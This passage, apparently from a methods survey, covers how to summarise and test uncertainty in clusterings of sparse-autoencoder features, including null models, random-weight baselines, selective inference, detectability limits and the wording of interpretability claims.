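Balocchi and Wade's method, WASABI, reports a few weighted partitions. It chooses $L$ representatives to minimise the average VI between each sampled partition and its nearest representative. Like k-means, the algorithm assigns every sample to the nearest representative, replaces each representative with the partition with the lowest average VI to the samples in its group, and repeats. A representative's weight is the share of samples in its group. With $L$ = 1, the result is the usual VI estimate.

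For the six features, the best single representative is P3, at an average distance of 0.37 bits, and the best two are P1 and P2, at 0.11 bits. With two representatives, P3 is no longer in the summary, and its 25 samples count towards P1, which is slightly closer to it than P2 is. P1's weight is therefore 65%, although its probability is 40%, and a caption should explain the difference. Balocchi and Wade suggest increasing the number of representatives, $L$, until adding more brings little improvement. Deciding when the improvement is small enough to stop is a matter of judgement.

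They also work out how much each item contributes to the VI between two representatives. If item $i$ is in clusters of sizes $a_i$ and $b_i$ in the two partitions, and those clusters have $c_i$ members in common, its contribution can be written as

$$\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{a_i\, b_i}{c_i^2}$$

D accounts for 0.60 of the 1.00 bit between P1 and P2, E and F for about 0.10 each, and A, B and C for about 0.07 each. In a large dictionary, a ranking like this would help readers find the features whose placement differs most.

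On the 600 points from two overlapping groups, WASABI found both the one-cluster partition and a sensible two-cluster partition, with weights of about 0.50 each. Balocchi and Wade also applied it to 1,309 neurons from the auditory cortex, grouped by the brain areas they project to. Three representatives had between 18 and 22 clusters. The groups that project to a single area were stable, while those that project to several areas merged or split from one representative to the next. Clusters of features like D that respond to several kinds of text might also merge or split in this way.

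Kirkley and Newman (2021), in *Representative community divisions of networks*, choose the representatives by description length. They look for the shortest encoding of all the sampled partitions that gives a few in full and describes each of the others by its differences from one of these. They add a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each representative, usually set to 1, because otherwise the number of representatives would keep growing with the number of samples. For the six features, a second representative would shorten the description by less than half a bit per partition, so the method keeps only P3. WASABI with $L$ = 2 reports P1 and P2 from the same samples. The number of representatives is therefore partly the analyst's choice, and a paper shouldn't present it as the number of ways the model organises its features.

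Peixoto's approach to consensus and dissensus among partitions also sorts the samples into groups. According to Kirkley and Newman, it infers the groups with a statistical model and describes each by a distribution over partitions instead of a single representative. This retains the uncertainty within each group but makes the summary harder to draw.

### What a co-clustering heat map hides

Many papers show uncertainty as a heat map of the co-clustering matrix, with a dark square for each stable cluster. This gives a good overview, but the matrix contains only pairwise information, and very different sets of partitions can produce the same one. Suppose that every pair among three features has a co-clustering probability of 0.5. The three features might form one cluster half of the time and three separate clusters the other half. Or four partitions might be equally likely, one with all three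 features together and three that each separate a different feature from the other two, in which case the three are never all apart.

Wade and Ghahramani add that a heat map does not precisely measure the overall uncertainty. In their examples, it made the posterior look more certain than the 95% credible ball did.

Chance agreement can also make an entry look meaningful. *Multiresolution Consensus Clustering in Networks* (2017) calculates the entries expected if the sampled partitions were random. As with the ARI, the expected values depend on how "random" is defined. Shuffling the features while keeping the cluster sizes of P1, P2 and P3 gives an expected entry of 0.39 for any pair. The entry of 0.40 between D and E is therefore not evidence that they tend to cluster together, whereas the entries of 0 between A and E and 1 between E and F are far from the expected value.

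A heat map of 16,384 features printed 2,048 pixels wide averages 64 entries in each pixel, so readers can't see a single feature's row. The order of the rows also matters, because sorting them by one partition makes that partition's clusters look like the natural ones. A paper can show the heat map as an overview and print the actual entries for the features its argument relies on.

### Matching the summary to the question

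| Question | Summary | Result for the six features | With tens of thousands of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single partition should a figure show? | Lowest expected VI | P3 | Feasible without the full matrix |
| How far do the partitions spread? | Credible ball | 0.54 bits around P3 | Cheap, but the radius is hard to interpret |
| Which placements hold together? | CHIPS | {A, B, C} {E, F}; D unassigned | Slow, and may cover few features |
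| Is this particular partition plausible? | Conformal set | P1, P2 and P3 are; a single cluster isn't | Feasible |
| What are the main alternatives? | WASABI | P1 (65%) and P2 (35%) | Feasible if the clusters are not too numerous |
| Do these two features belong together? | Co-clustering probability | 0.40 for D and E | Cheap for selected pairs |

The amount of computation depends mainly on whether a method compares all pairs of features. Wade and Ghahramani search for the best partition with an approximation based on the full co-clustering matrix, so the computation grows with the square of the number of features. Friel and Rastelli avoid both the matrix and the approximation. Their search time grows only in proportion to the number of features, though it also increases with the number of samples. Once the best partition is found, a credible ball requires one distance per sample. A conformal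 set with 5,000 training and 1,000 calibration partitions requires five million distances, which is a lot of computation but easy to divide among machines.

WASABI's running time also grows in proportion to the number of features, but it can grow with the square of the largest number of clusters in the search, so going from 50 clusters to 500 could make it about 100 times slower. CHIPS is the hardest to scale. For 16,384 features, a direct implementation would consider about 134 million additions from each starting point, before counting the choice of cluster. Page and colleagues tested it on at most 400 items, and a difficult case with about 100 items needed at least 150 starting points and 10,000 draws to give a consistent answer. Treating features that share a cluster in every sample as a single block can reduce this work without losing anything, as long as coverage counts every member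 of the block.

All of these summaries need only a list of partitions of the same items, so researchers can also apply them to bootstrap resamples, clustering runs with new seeds, or retrained dictionaries with matched features. Kirkley and Newman designed theirs for any algorithm that returns several partitions. The calculations stay the same, but the percentages become shares of runs rather than degrees of belief about the right grouping. A 95% ball contains 95% of the runs, and a WASABI weight of 65% for P1 means that 65% of the runs are nearest to P1. A CHIPS result of {A, B, C} {E, F} at 100% means that every run produced those groupings. For a grid of settings, these shares depend on the mix of settings, as co-clustering frequencies do.

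The conformal guarantee carries over well to runs that differ only in independent random seeds, because it then applies to the next run of the same kind and requires no thinning. With 10 calibration runs, however, $\hat{p}$ can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, so a 95% set would include every possible partition. The set needs at least 20 calibration runs, in addition to the training runs, before it can exclude any partition.

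CHIPS is easier to misuse because it always returns a result, even from a few runs. It searches a huge number of subpartitions for one that the runs agree on, so some of the agreement will be due to chance. A researcher can find the subpartition using half of the runs and report how often it holds in the other half. The same check is worthwhile for posterior draws when the sample is small.

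## Tests against random data, other structures and known answers

Most clustering algorithms return a partition even when the data has no clusters. A researcher who claims that a model's features form groups therefore has to show that data without groups would have given a different result.

Peixoto shows how apparent communities can arise by chance, using a graph of 5,000 nodes in which every link was equally likely and nodes had three links on average. He plots its table of links with the nodes in different orders. Two of the orders show clear blocks, as if some groups of nodes were more likely to be linked, but the blocks in one bear little relation to those in the other. Both patterns exist in this graph, but another graph generated in the same way would have different ones. Zhang and Peixoto note that maximising modularity tends to find such spurious communities in random graphs and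 even in trees.

### Features from models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem one step earlier, in the features. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model. In the first version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. The third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

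A language model wrote explanations for 100 random features from each SAE. Given only an explanation and a text with some tokens marked, it then judged whether the feature fired on those tokens. The scores for trained and random models were much closer to each other than to the control's scores. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern with other dictionary sizes and, for a small and a medium-sized model, with ten times as much training text.

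Some of the random models' features look interpretable. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with random weights and original embeddings, one feature's explanation is roughly that it detects adjectives describing size, but in all its printed examples it fires on the word "small". A random network still gives similar activations to different occurrences of the same word, so an SAE can learn a detector for that word even though the network has learned nothing about size.

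Heap and colleagues could tell trained models from random ones by how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while most features in random models kept responding to only one or a few. The researchers conclude that a high average explanation score is poor evidence that SAEs on trained models find anything of interest, but not that these SAEs find nothing.

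The result has held up, with qualifications. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted it but attributed part of it to the explanation method. That is plausible because features for single words are the easiest to explain. Gerasimov and colleagues also conclude that a feature with a plausible explanation may not reappear when the SAE is retrained with another seed.

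Other methods pass the random-weights test more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's dimensions, without an SAE. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.84 on three trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 on random versions of them, where guessing gives 0.50. No candidate features passed the paper's threshold in two of the random versions, and 11 of 175 did in the third. The test used only one random version of each model, so it doesn't show how much these counts vary from one random version to another.

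None of these studies clustered the random models' features. If a random model keeps the original embeddings, its features for related words might well form clusters with sensible labels, because the embeddings already place related words near each other. A study of feature clusters should therefore run its whole procedure, including the clustering and labelling, on a random model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. They fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let each decoder vector move only as far as a cosine of 0.8 from its random start. These are their averages over three runs for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2b:

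| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed, covariance matched to real activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder fixed, all directions equally likely | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder fixed, all directions equally likely | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

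Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. In their own significance tests across layers and models, the trained SAEs explained more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on detection in 21 and on editing in 20. With three runs on each side, real differences in the remaining comparisons could easily have been missed. A cosine of 0.8 also leaves up to 36% of a vector's squared length to be learned, so the best baseline isn't really random. They are still right on the narrower point that a respectable score on these tests doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

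The fixed decoder with directions drawn uniformly at random is also useful for testing clusters, because its decoder vectors have no groups. If its features still form clusters for code and mathematics when grouped by which ones fire together, those clusters do not depend on learned decoder directions.

### What each null model tests

A null model keeps some properties of the real data and randomises the rest, so a difference between the real data and the null model shows only that the randomised properties matter.

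| Null model | What it keeps | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature's activations shuffled across all tokens | How often each feature fires | Features do not fire independently |
| Each feature's activations shuffled within documents | How often each feature fires in each document | Features fire together more closely than shared documents explain |
| Decoder vectors in uniformly random directions | The number of vectors | The vectors favour some directions |
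| Gaussian decoder vectors with matched covariance | The overall stretch of the cloud of vectors | The cloud has clumps or some other non-Gaussian shape |
| One random rotation of the whole dictionary | Every cosine within the dictionary | The directions match something outside it, such as another dictionary |
| Random graph with matched numbers of links | How many links each feature has | Links are concentrated in ways that popularity doesn't explain |
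| Random weights in the language model | The architecture, text and SAE method | Training the model contributed to the result |

Shuffling each feature's activations across all tokens is a weak test for clusters. The six invented features would almost certainly pass it, since code features fire together in code, but so would features that range gradually from code to mathematics without a gap. Rotating the whole dictionary cannot test clusters based on cosine similarity, because rotation leaves those similarities, and therefore the clusters, unchanged.

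Random vectors are a harder baseline to beat when their covariance matches that of the activations. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, matching the covariance raised the variance explained by a fixed decoder from 0.43 to 0.57, so some of what looks like learned structure reflects only the covariance of the activations. Li and colleagues also use a matched Gaussian as the baseline for their clustering entropy.

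Graphs built from similarities contain many triangles even when the vectors have no clusters, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be very far from C. A random graph with matched numbers of links has few triangles, so a similarity graph can appear clustered by comparison even when its vectors are not. A better baseline is to generate random vectors with matched covariance, build a graph from them in the same way, and cluster that graph.

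After running the procedure on $R$ null data sets, the researcher can calculate a p-value from any score of cluster quality:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null data sets with a score at least as high}\}}{1 + R}$$

The algorithm has to search each null data set as thoroughly as it searched the real one. Suppose a researcher picks the three most similar of the six features, A, B and C, and compares them with all 20 possible groups of three. The chosen group ranks first out of 20, but a p-value of 0.05 would be misleading because some group of three ranks first in any data set, including pure noise. A fair test compares the chosen group with the best group of three in each null data set.

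### Testing clusters on the data that defined them

The same mistake occurs when a researcher clusters the data and then tests whether the clusters differ. If a researcher draws 100 numbers from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and splits them at the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6. A standard test that assumes the halves were fixed beforehand has a standard error of 0.2, which puts the difference 8 standard errors from zero. Practically every such sample would therefore show a highly significant difference, although there is only one group.

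Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) correct for this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They assume that each item is a true position plus Gaussian noise, with the same variance in every coordinate. The null hypothesis is that the average true position is the same in both clusters. Their p-value is

$$p = P\left(\phi \ge \|\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2\| \ \middle|\ \phi \in S\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the cluster averages, and $\phi$ is the distance that noise alone would produce between them. The set $S$ contains the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters if we moved them closer together or farther apart along the line between their averages and left everything else unchanged.

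In the example, suppose the algorithm would return the same two halves only if their averages differed by at least 1.58. If the two halves had been chosen beforehand, noise alone would produce a difference of at least 1.6 about once in 800 trillion tries, and a difference of at least 1.58 about once in 360 trillion. The p-value is the first probability divided by the second, about 0.45, so the test finds no evidence of two groups.

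If the assumptions hold and the variance is known, the test rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time at the 5% level, whereas the naive test in the example rejects it almost every time. Overestimating the variance makes the test miss more real differences, and underestimating it produces more false positives. Chen and Witten later extended the approach to k-means.

For feature clusters, the null hypothesis is a bigger problem than the variance. Suppose the true positions of 1,000 features are spread evenly along a line. Cutting the line anywhere gives two groups with different average positions, so a valid test with enough precision will correctly reject the null hypothesis. The rejection shows that the features aren't all noisy copies of one vector, which hardly anyone believed they were, but it doesn't show that there is a gap between the groups.

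Whether splitting the data works depends on what the researcher splits. If the clustered items are tokens, the researcher could cluster half of them and test the other half, but the held-out tokens would have no cluster labels. Assigning each one to the nearest cluster uses the same values that the researcher wants to test. For example, assigning another 100 numbers from the same bell curve to the nearer centre would again produce two groups about 1.6 apart.

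For features clustered by joint firing, a better split is to divide the documents in two, cluster the features on one half, and test the clusters on the other. Every feature that fires in both halves keeps its label. This split fails if the halves share near-copies of documents. It also doesn't work for clusters based on decoder cosines, which are the same in both halves.

Thinning splits each measurement instead. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Data Thinning for Convolution-Closed Distributions*. For joint-firing counts, the researcher assigns each joint firing to one of two sets by tossing a coin. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, the two sets are independent. If a count has mean $m$ and variance $V$, the correlation between its two parts is

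$$\frac{V - m}{V + m}$$

Text often violates the Poisson assumption badly. D and E fired together in 200 blocks, but these came from only 10 documents, so the count had a variance of about 4,000. Thinning it would give two parts with a correlation of 0.90, and the second would mostly repeat the chance patterns in the first. Assigning each whole document to one part avoids this. Thinning Gaussian measurements has a similar weakness, because the researcher must know the noise variance. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the parts have a correlation of 1/3.

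### Curves, trees and overlapping groups

Features can have real structure without forming clusters. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Suppose that a dictionary has 12 features for the months, evenly spaced round a circle, and that an algorithm divides them into three groups of four consecutive months. It can place the cuts in four equally good ways. Averaged over these, neighbouring months share a cluster with probability 0.75, months two steps apart with probability 0.50, months three steps apart with probability 0.25, and more distant months never do.

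These probabilities decline steadily with the distance between months, which is the sign of a curve. Real clusters would give probabilities near 1 within groups, near 0 between them, and intermediate values for a few items like D. In a posterior over partitions, the steady decline would appear as uncertainty about which months belong together, even though nothing about the months is uncertain.

Features that lie along a continuous curve can appear to give overwhelming evidence for clusters. If 10,000 features form a ring and each is linked to the five nearest on either side, cutting the ring into 100 equal arcs leaves 97% of the links inside arcs. Chance would give 1%, so the modularity is 0.96. By a rough calculation, describing the ring with the basic SBM also takes over 200,000 fewer bits with these 100 groups than with one. Comparing the two fits would therefore reject a single group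 with near certainty, even though the arcs are arbitrary and shifting every cut by one feature would work equally well. Peixoto's comparison of the SBM to a histogram applies here, because a histogram can describe a smooth distribution well, but its bars should not be taken for separate populations.

SAE training can add to the problem by cutting a curved or flat region into separate features. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue that a concept with several dimensions can have many valid sets of SAE features, so different seeds should be expected to give different sets. For example, eight decoder vectors spaced evenly round a circle, with one active at a time, capture on average 95% of the squared length of points on the circle. Rotating all eight by the same angle gives a different set of features that captures exactly as much. Any grouping of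 the eight therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of angle, however carefully they are clustered.

Trees need a different check, because hierarchical clustering returns a tree even when the data has no tree structure. In a true tree, the distance between two features is the length of the path between them. Any four features can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the pairs gives one sum for each split. In a tree, the two largest sums are equal. Four points spaced evenly round a circle, with neighbours 1 apart and opposite points 2 apart, give sums of 2, 2 and 4. The two largest are 4 and 2, so no tree fits these points exactly. With noisy distances, the two largest sums will never match perfectly, so the researcher has to compare the mismatch with that in simulated trees.

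A researcher can choose between descriptions by fitting each to part of the data and comparing how well they predict the rest. The descriptions might be a partition, a partition with overlaps, a tree, and a curve on which nearby features tend to fire together. Peixoto uses stochastic block models in a similar way to predict missing links. In the football network, the model assigned a hypothetical missing game between two teams from the same conference about 76 times the probability of one between teams from different conferences.

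D shows how this could work. Suppose that features in the same cluster have a link in new documents with probability 0.9, and features in different clusters with probability 0.1. The posterior over partitions gives P1, P2 and P3 weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A rival description puts D in both the code and the mathematics cluster. The researcher now checks whether D has links to A and to E in documents that neither description has used:

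| Links in new documents | Probability under the partitions | Probability under overlap |
|---|---|---|
| To both A and E | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| To A only | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| To E only | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| To neither | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Links to both would favour overlap by a factor of about 12, links to only one would favour the partitions by a factor of 3 or 4, and links to neither would favour the partitions by a factor of 27. One feature is not enough to decide between them, but a researcher can add up the evidence over thousands of pairs, ideally from many separate documents. The posterior over partitions cannot show overlap, because overlap has a prior probability of zero.

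Such comparisons can also change how researchers describe a whole network, because a researcher who tries only models with dense clusters will find dense clusters. When Zhang and Peixoto compared their model of densely linked communities with the general SBM on real networks, the results ranged from very similar to very different. In many cases, traditional methods had exaggerated nodes' tendency to link within their own group.

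### Planted clusters and calibration

To check a posterior, a researcher can plant clusters in simulated data, so that the right answer is known, then run the full analysis and repeat this many times. The method is calibrated if, at every level, the co-clustering probability roughly matches the fraction of pairs that share a planted cluster. For example, about 80% of all feature pairs given a probability of about 80% should share a planted cluster, as should about 40% of pairs given 0.40, the value for D and E.

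Calibration can reveal overconfidence that no single analysis would show. If a model counts every piece of evidence twice, as an SBM might when many links come from the same block of text, its odds are the squares of the correct ones. Assuming even prior odds, the results would be as follows:

| Stated co-clustering probability | Pairs that really belong together |
|---|---|
| 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 67% |
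| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 91% |

The check needs many synthetic data sets, because pairs from the same data set are not independent. For instance, D's entries with E and F are correlated. With 400 independent pairs at 80%, the observed share would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

The result also depends on how the researcher plants the clusters. If the partitions are drawn from the prior and the data from the model, an exact posterior is calibrated by construction, so any failure points to a programming error or a sampler that hasn't explored enough. This is a sensible first check, but it doesn't test how well the method works on real features. If the planted clusters are unlike those typical of the prior, the posterior probabilities can be miscalibrated even when the code is correct. For example, a Chinese restaurant process with a concentration of 1, used as the prior,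 gives any two features a 50% chance of sharing a cluster. If every synthetic data set has ten equal clusters, only about 10% of pairs share one, and with weak data the posterior probabilities will be far too high.

The more informative tests use data that breaks the model's assumptions in ways that real features might, such as overlapping groups, very unequal firing rates, or many joint firings from a few documents. A researcher can run the same tests on co-clustering frequencies from resampling. There is no reason to expect these frequencies to be calibrated, but the tests show how often two features that cluster together in 80% of resamples truly belong to the same group in the kind of data tested.

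Planting clusters among ready-made features also skips the step in which the SAE has to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues tested that step with 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. The SAEs had the right dictionary size and the right number of active features:

| Type of SAE | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, frequencies varied |
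|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| The other three types | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the harder test, all four SAE types recovered almost exclusively the most common features, yet they explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction did not reveal the failure. The test is severe because the number of active features was a fifth of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7% in the same study's Gemma-2-2b SAEs with 160 active features. The simulation also leaves out the correlations in how real features fire. Still, a posterior could be perfectly calibrated for the features the SAE recovers even if the SAE misses most of the planted ones. A full test would plant groups of features in synthetic activations, train the SAE, cluster its features, and compare the clusters with the planted groups.

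### When no method can find the groups

Some planted groups are too faint for any method. Peixoto describes the limit for large, sparse graphs from an SBM with $B$ groups of equal size. Let the probability of a link be $c_{in}/N$ within a group and $c_{out}/N$ between groups, where $N$ is the number of nodes, and let $k$ be the average number of links per node. The groups are detectable only if

$$c_{in} - c_{out} > B\sqrt{k}$$

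For two groups and an average of 9 links per feature, the difference between $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ must exceed 2 × 3 = 6. Since $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ average 9, the limit is $c_{in}$ = 12 and $c_{out}$ = 6. Half the features are in a given feature's own group, so at the limit it has on average 6 links to its own group and 3 to the other. Weaker preferences are real, but no method can use them to identify which features belong together better than chance, even if it knows $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ exactly.

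| Average links per feature | Difference needed between $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ | Links to own group at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 75% |
| 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 25 | 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 20 | 55% |

Below the limit, the correct posterior gives every pair of features a co-clustering probability of about 50%. These probabilities are calibrated but uninformative, so a calibration test should also include a measure of how far the probabilities spread towards 0 and 1.

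Adding features doesn't help, because each one adds an unknown membership as well as links. More links per feature help, as do several independent graphs of the same features. Lowering the similarity threshold adds links, but this helps only if the extra links still favour a feature's own group.

With more than four groups, there is also a range in which the groups are detectable in principle but no known efficient method can find them. Peixoto explains that the posterior in this range has a vast number of peaks that are almost as probable as the right answer but have nothing in common with it. Chains started from different points would probably disagree, and running them longer would be unlikely to help.

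The exact limit applies only to graphs from an SBM. Real feature graphs have more triangles, and the original similarities contain information that the graph discards. But the limit still matters when a researcher finds no groups. In a graph with 9 links per feature, features may still link moderately more often within groups than between them. Planting groups of that strength in a graph of the same size and density would show whether the method could have found them.

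## Which claims the uncertainty permits

A single clustering can lead to several claims that need different evidence. In the invented example, A, B and C share a cluster in all 100 partitions, but only 75 partitions have two clusters, and no placement of D occurs in more than 40. Readers cannot see these differences if an author writes only that the model "has a code cluster and a mathematics cluster".

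### Seven claims in order of strength

The table starts with the weakest claim. The last column gives sentences that an author could fairly write about the six features if the 100 partitions came from resampled documents. The ablation results come from the earlier example, but the null result is new. Suppose that the researcher made 99 null data sets by shuffling each feature's activations within documents, and that none clustered as strongly as the real data.

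| Claim | Evidence required | Result that would defeat it | Fair sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is some grouping | The whole procedure gives a clearly weaker result on null data | Null data cluster as strongly, or a curve predicts new data better | "The features clustered more strongly than in any of 99 shuffled data sets (p = 0.01)." |
| These features belong together | They share a cluster in nearly all runs, under every reasonable similarity measure | They often separate | "A, B and C shared a cluster in all 100 resamples." |
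| This cluster exists | Its members stay together and other features stay out | It often gains or loses members, or merges with another cluster | "A cluster with A, B and C but without E and F appeared in every resample. It included D in 35." |
| There are K clusters | The same number recurs under different priors and resolutions when nobody fixes it beforehand | The number changes with the settings | "There were two clusters in 75 resamples and three in 25." |
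| This is the partition | One partition accounts for nearly all the runs or posterior probability | Another partition is nearly as common | "The figure shows one of three partitions that occurred. The most frequent occurred in 40 resamples." |
| The model uses this cluster as a unit | Interventions on the cluster have an effect that interventions on similar groups lack | Adding or removing a member makes no clear difference | "Ablating E and F lowered mathematics accuracy by 40 ± 3 points. With D included, the drop was 42 ± 3." |
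| Other models have it too | The cluster recurs in models with other training data and designs, and more often than in null models | It fails to recur, or recurs just as often in models with random weights | "We studied one model." |

The order is only approximate. A partition determines every pair, every cluster and the number of clusters, so a claim about the whole partition can't have more support than a claim about any one of these. But in this example, 65 partitions contain the exact cluster {A, B, C} and 75 have two clusters, so the number of clusters has more support than the exact membership of that cluster.

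Making a claim less specific can increase its support without new data. The claim that A, B and C form a cluster with no other members holds in 65 of the 100 partitions, while the claim that they share a cluster that excludes E and F holds in all 100. Most arguments about a code cluster need only the second claim.

The best-supported claim about the code features is that A, B and C belong together. If the researcher chose these three features beforehand, finding them together in all 100 independent resamples gives a 95% interval with a lower limit of 96%. The interval applies to new samples of similar text, with the dictionary and the similarity measure unchanged. It doesn't apply to retraining, where Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual features can change while the space they span stays much the same. It also doesn't establish a gap between the clusters, which has to be tested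 against the null data.

The claim that the model has two groups has weaker support than the 75% figure suggests. If the partitions came from a posterior, that figure depends on the prior, and it ranges from 56% to 75% across the four priors tried earlier. An author can usually leave out the number of groups, because few arguments about a model depend on it.

Sampling more partitions cannot support the last two claims in the table. The claim about use requires interventions, and those in the example do not settle where D belongs. To support the claim about other models, a researcher has to examine those models too and compare clusters by the tokens on which they fire, because the features differ between models. Gordon and colleagues' finding that their token clusters stayed compact in larger Pythia models is a good start, but those models all belong to one family and were trained on the same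 text collection.

### Wording that goes beyond the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) report in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that about half of the claims in interpretability papers can be read as stronger than their methods allow. They sort evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association, where two things occur together. The next is intervention, where changing one thing changes another. The highest is counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened on a particular input if something had been different. They also class claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique as counterfactual.

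They compared the rung of the method with the rung of the wording for 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) were worded on a higher rung than the method, 23 of them by two rungs. In a typical case, researchers replace some activations, see the output change and describe the result as "the circuit", although other circuits might do the same job. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so a shortage of space doesn't explain it.

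The exact share of claims that are too strong is uncertain. A language model made the first set of ratings under human oversight, and seven language models then rated the same claims again. Depending on the model, between 34% and 66% of claims were rated too strong. Agreement on the wording was below the level the researchers had set in advance. When they stopped counting 12 claims that rested only on conventions such as the definite article, the share fell to 47%.

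The figure also depends heavily on how the verb "encodes" is classified. The rating instructions put it on the highest rung, but the same paper's checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Rating the papers by the checklist would find fewer problems. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, since it measures only how readers could interpret the wording.

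For clusters, the ladder is still a useful check. A co-clustering probability based on joint firing is evidence only of association, even at 0.99, whereas "The model handles arithmetic with this cluster" is at least a claim about interventions. The checklist also includes the alternatives that have not been ruled out, which for the six features would be P1, P2 and P3.

Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out one explanation. For an SAE, one such assumption is that training recovers the model's own features and not just one of several equally good sets. Of the 10 papers they picked from four areas of the field, none had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight relied wholly or partly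 on a validation measure, such as the effect of an ablation, where they should have stated their assumptions.

Two people then rated 30 papers and again found no such section, but this adds little evidence because they saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would not show a section of the main text. The case for disclosure therefore rests on the 10 papers, which one person rated, and on the argument itself. The argument seems sound to the extent that readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

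Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and number the assumptions. For each core assumption, they ask for a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, along with an explanation of how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed. A clustering paper could list the assumption that every feature belongs to exactly one cluster, and test it by checking whether D fires with both A and E in new documents. If it did, the author would have to replace "D's cluster is uncertain" with "D belongs to both".

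Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. Stating a test helps prevent this, because readers can see whether the author ran it.

### Four failures with different remedies

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates. It distinguishes four failures, all of which can affect a clustering:

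| Failure | Meaning | In the six-feature example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, seed or settings | D moves because the text sample is small | More text or more runs |
| Misspecification | Even the best allowed explanation fits poorly | D belongs to both groups, and no partition can express that | A model with overlapping groups |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | P1, P2 and P3 fit equally well however much text there is | Another kind of evidence, or a report of all three |
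| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measured something other than what the claim is about | The author presents joint firing as evidence of function | An intervention, or a narrower claim |

A value of 0.40 for D and E could result from any of the first three failures. More text of the same kind helps only with the first, so an author who reports the value should also try to find out which failure caused it.

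The paper makes non-identifiability precise by giving every explanation $e$ a risk:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[\delta\big(q_{model},\ q_e\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question about the model, such as how far ablating a certain group lowers accuracy. The distribution $\mu$ determines how much each question counts, $q_{model}$ is the true answer, $q_e$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $\delta$ is the size of the error. If even the lowest risk is high, the allowed explanations are too limited. If several explanations share the lowest risk, these questions give no basis for choosing between them.

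A toy example in the paper shows how this happens. A model has one yes-or-no input and two internal nodes, left and right, that each copy it. The output is on if either node is on. To test an explanation, the researcher switches off every node the explanation leaves out and checks whether the output stays correct. "Left only", "right only" and "both" all pass perfectly. A preference for small explanations rules out "both", the complete description, and leaves two that differ only in which node they include.

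A second test, forcing each node on while the input is off, settles the matter. When the researcher forces the left node on, the real output turns on, but "right only" predicts that it will stay off. "Left only" fails in the same way when the researcher forces the right node on. Without this second test, the researcher should report that either pathway suffices.

More data of the same kind would not have helped. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains why in general terms. Any rule $q(z \mid o)$ that links something hidden, $z$, to everything observed, $o$, gives a joint distribution $p(o)\,q(z \mid o)$ with the same distribution of observations, $p(o)$, so even knowing $p(o)$ perfectly would not show which rule is right. For example, if "D is a code feature" and "D is a mathematics feature" predict the same joint firing, counting joint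 firing in another million documents will not show which is true.

The position paper's recommended procedure has six steps:

1. State which behaviour and inputs the explanation covers, which questions it should answer, which explanations are allowed and how to measure errors.
2. Report the remaining error of the chosen explanation.
3. Work out whether the evidence supports one explanation or a whole class, and in the second case report the class.
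4. Give a confidence set, a posterior, bootstrap results or a sensitivity analysis.
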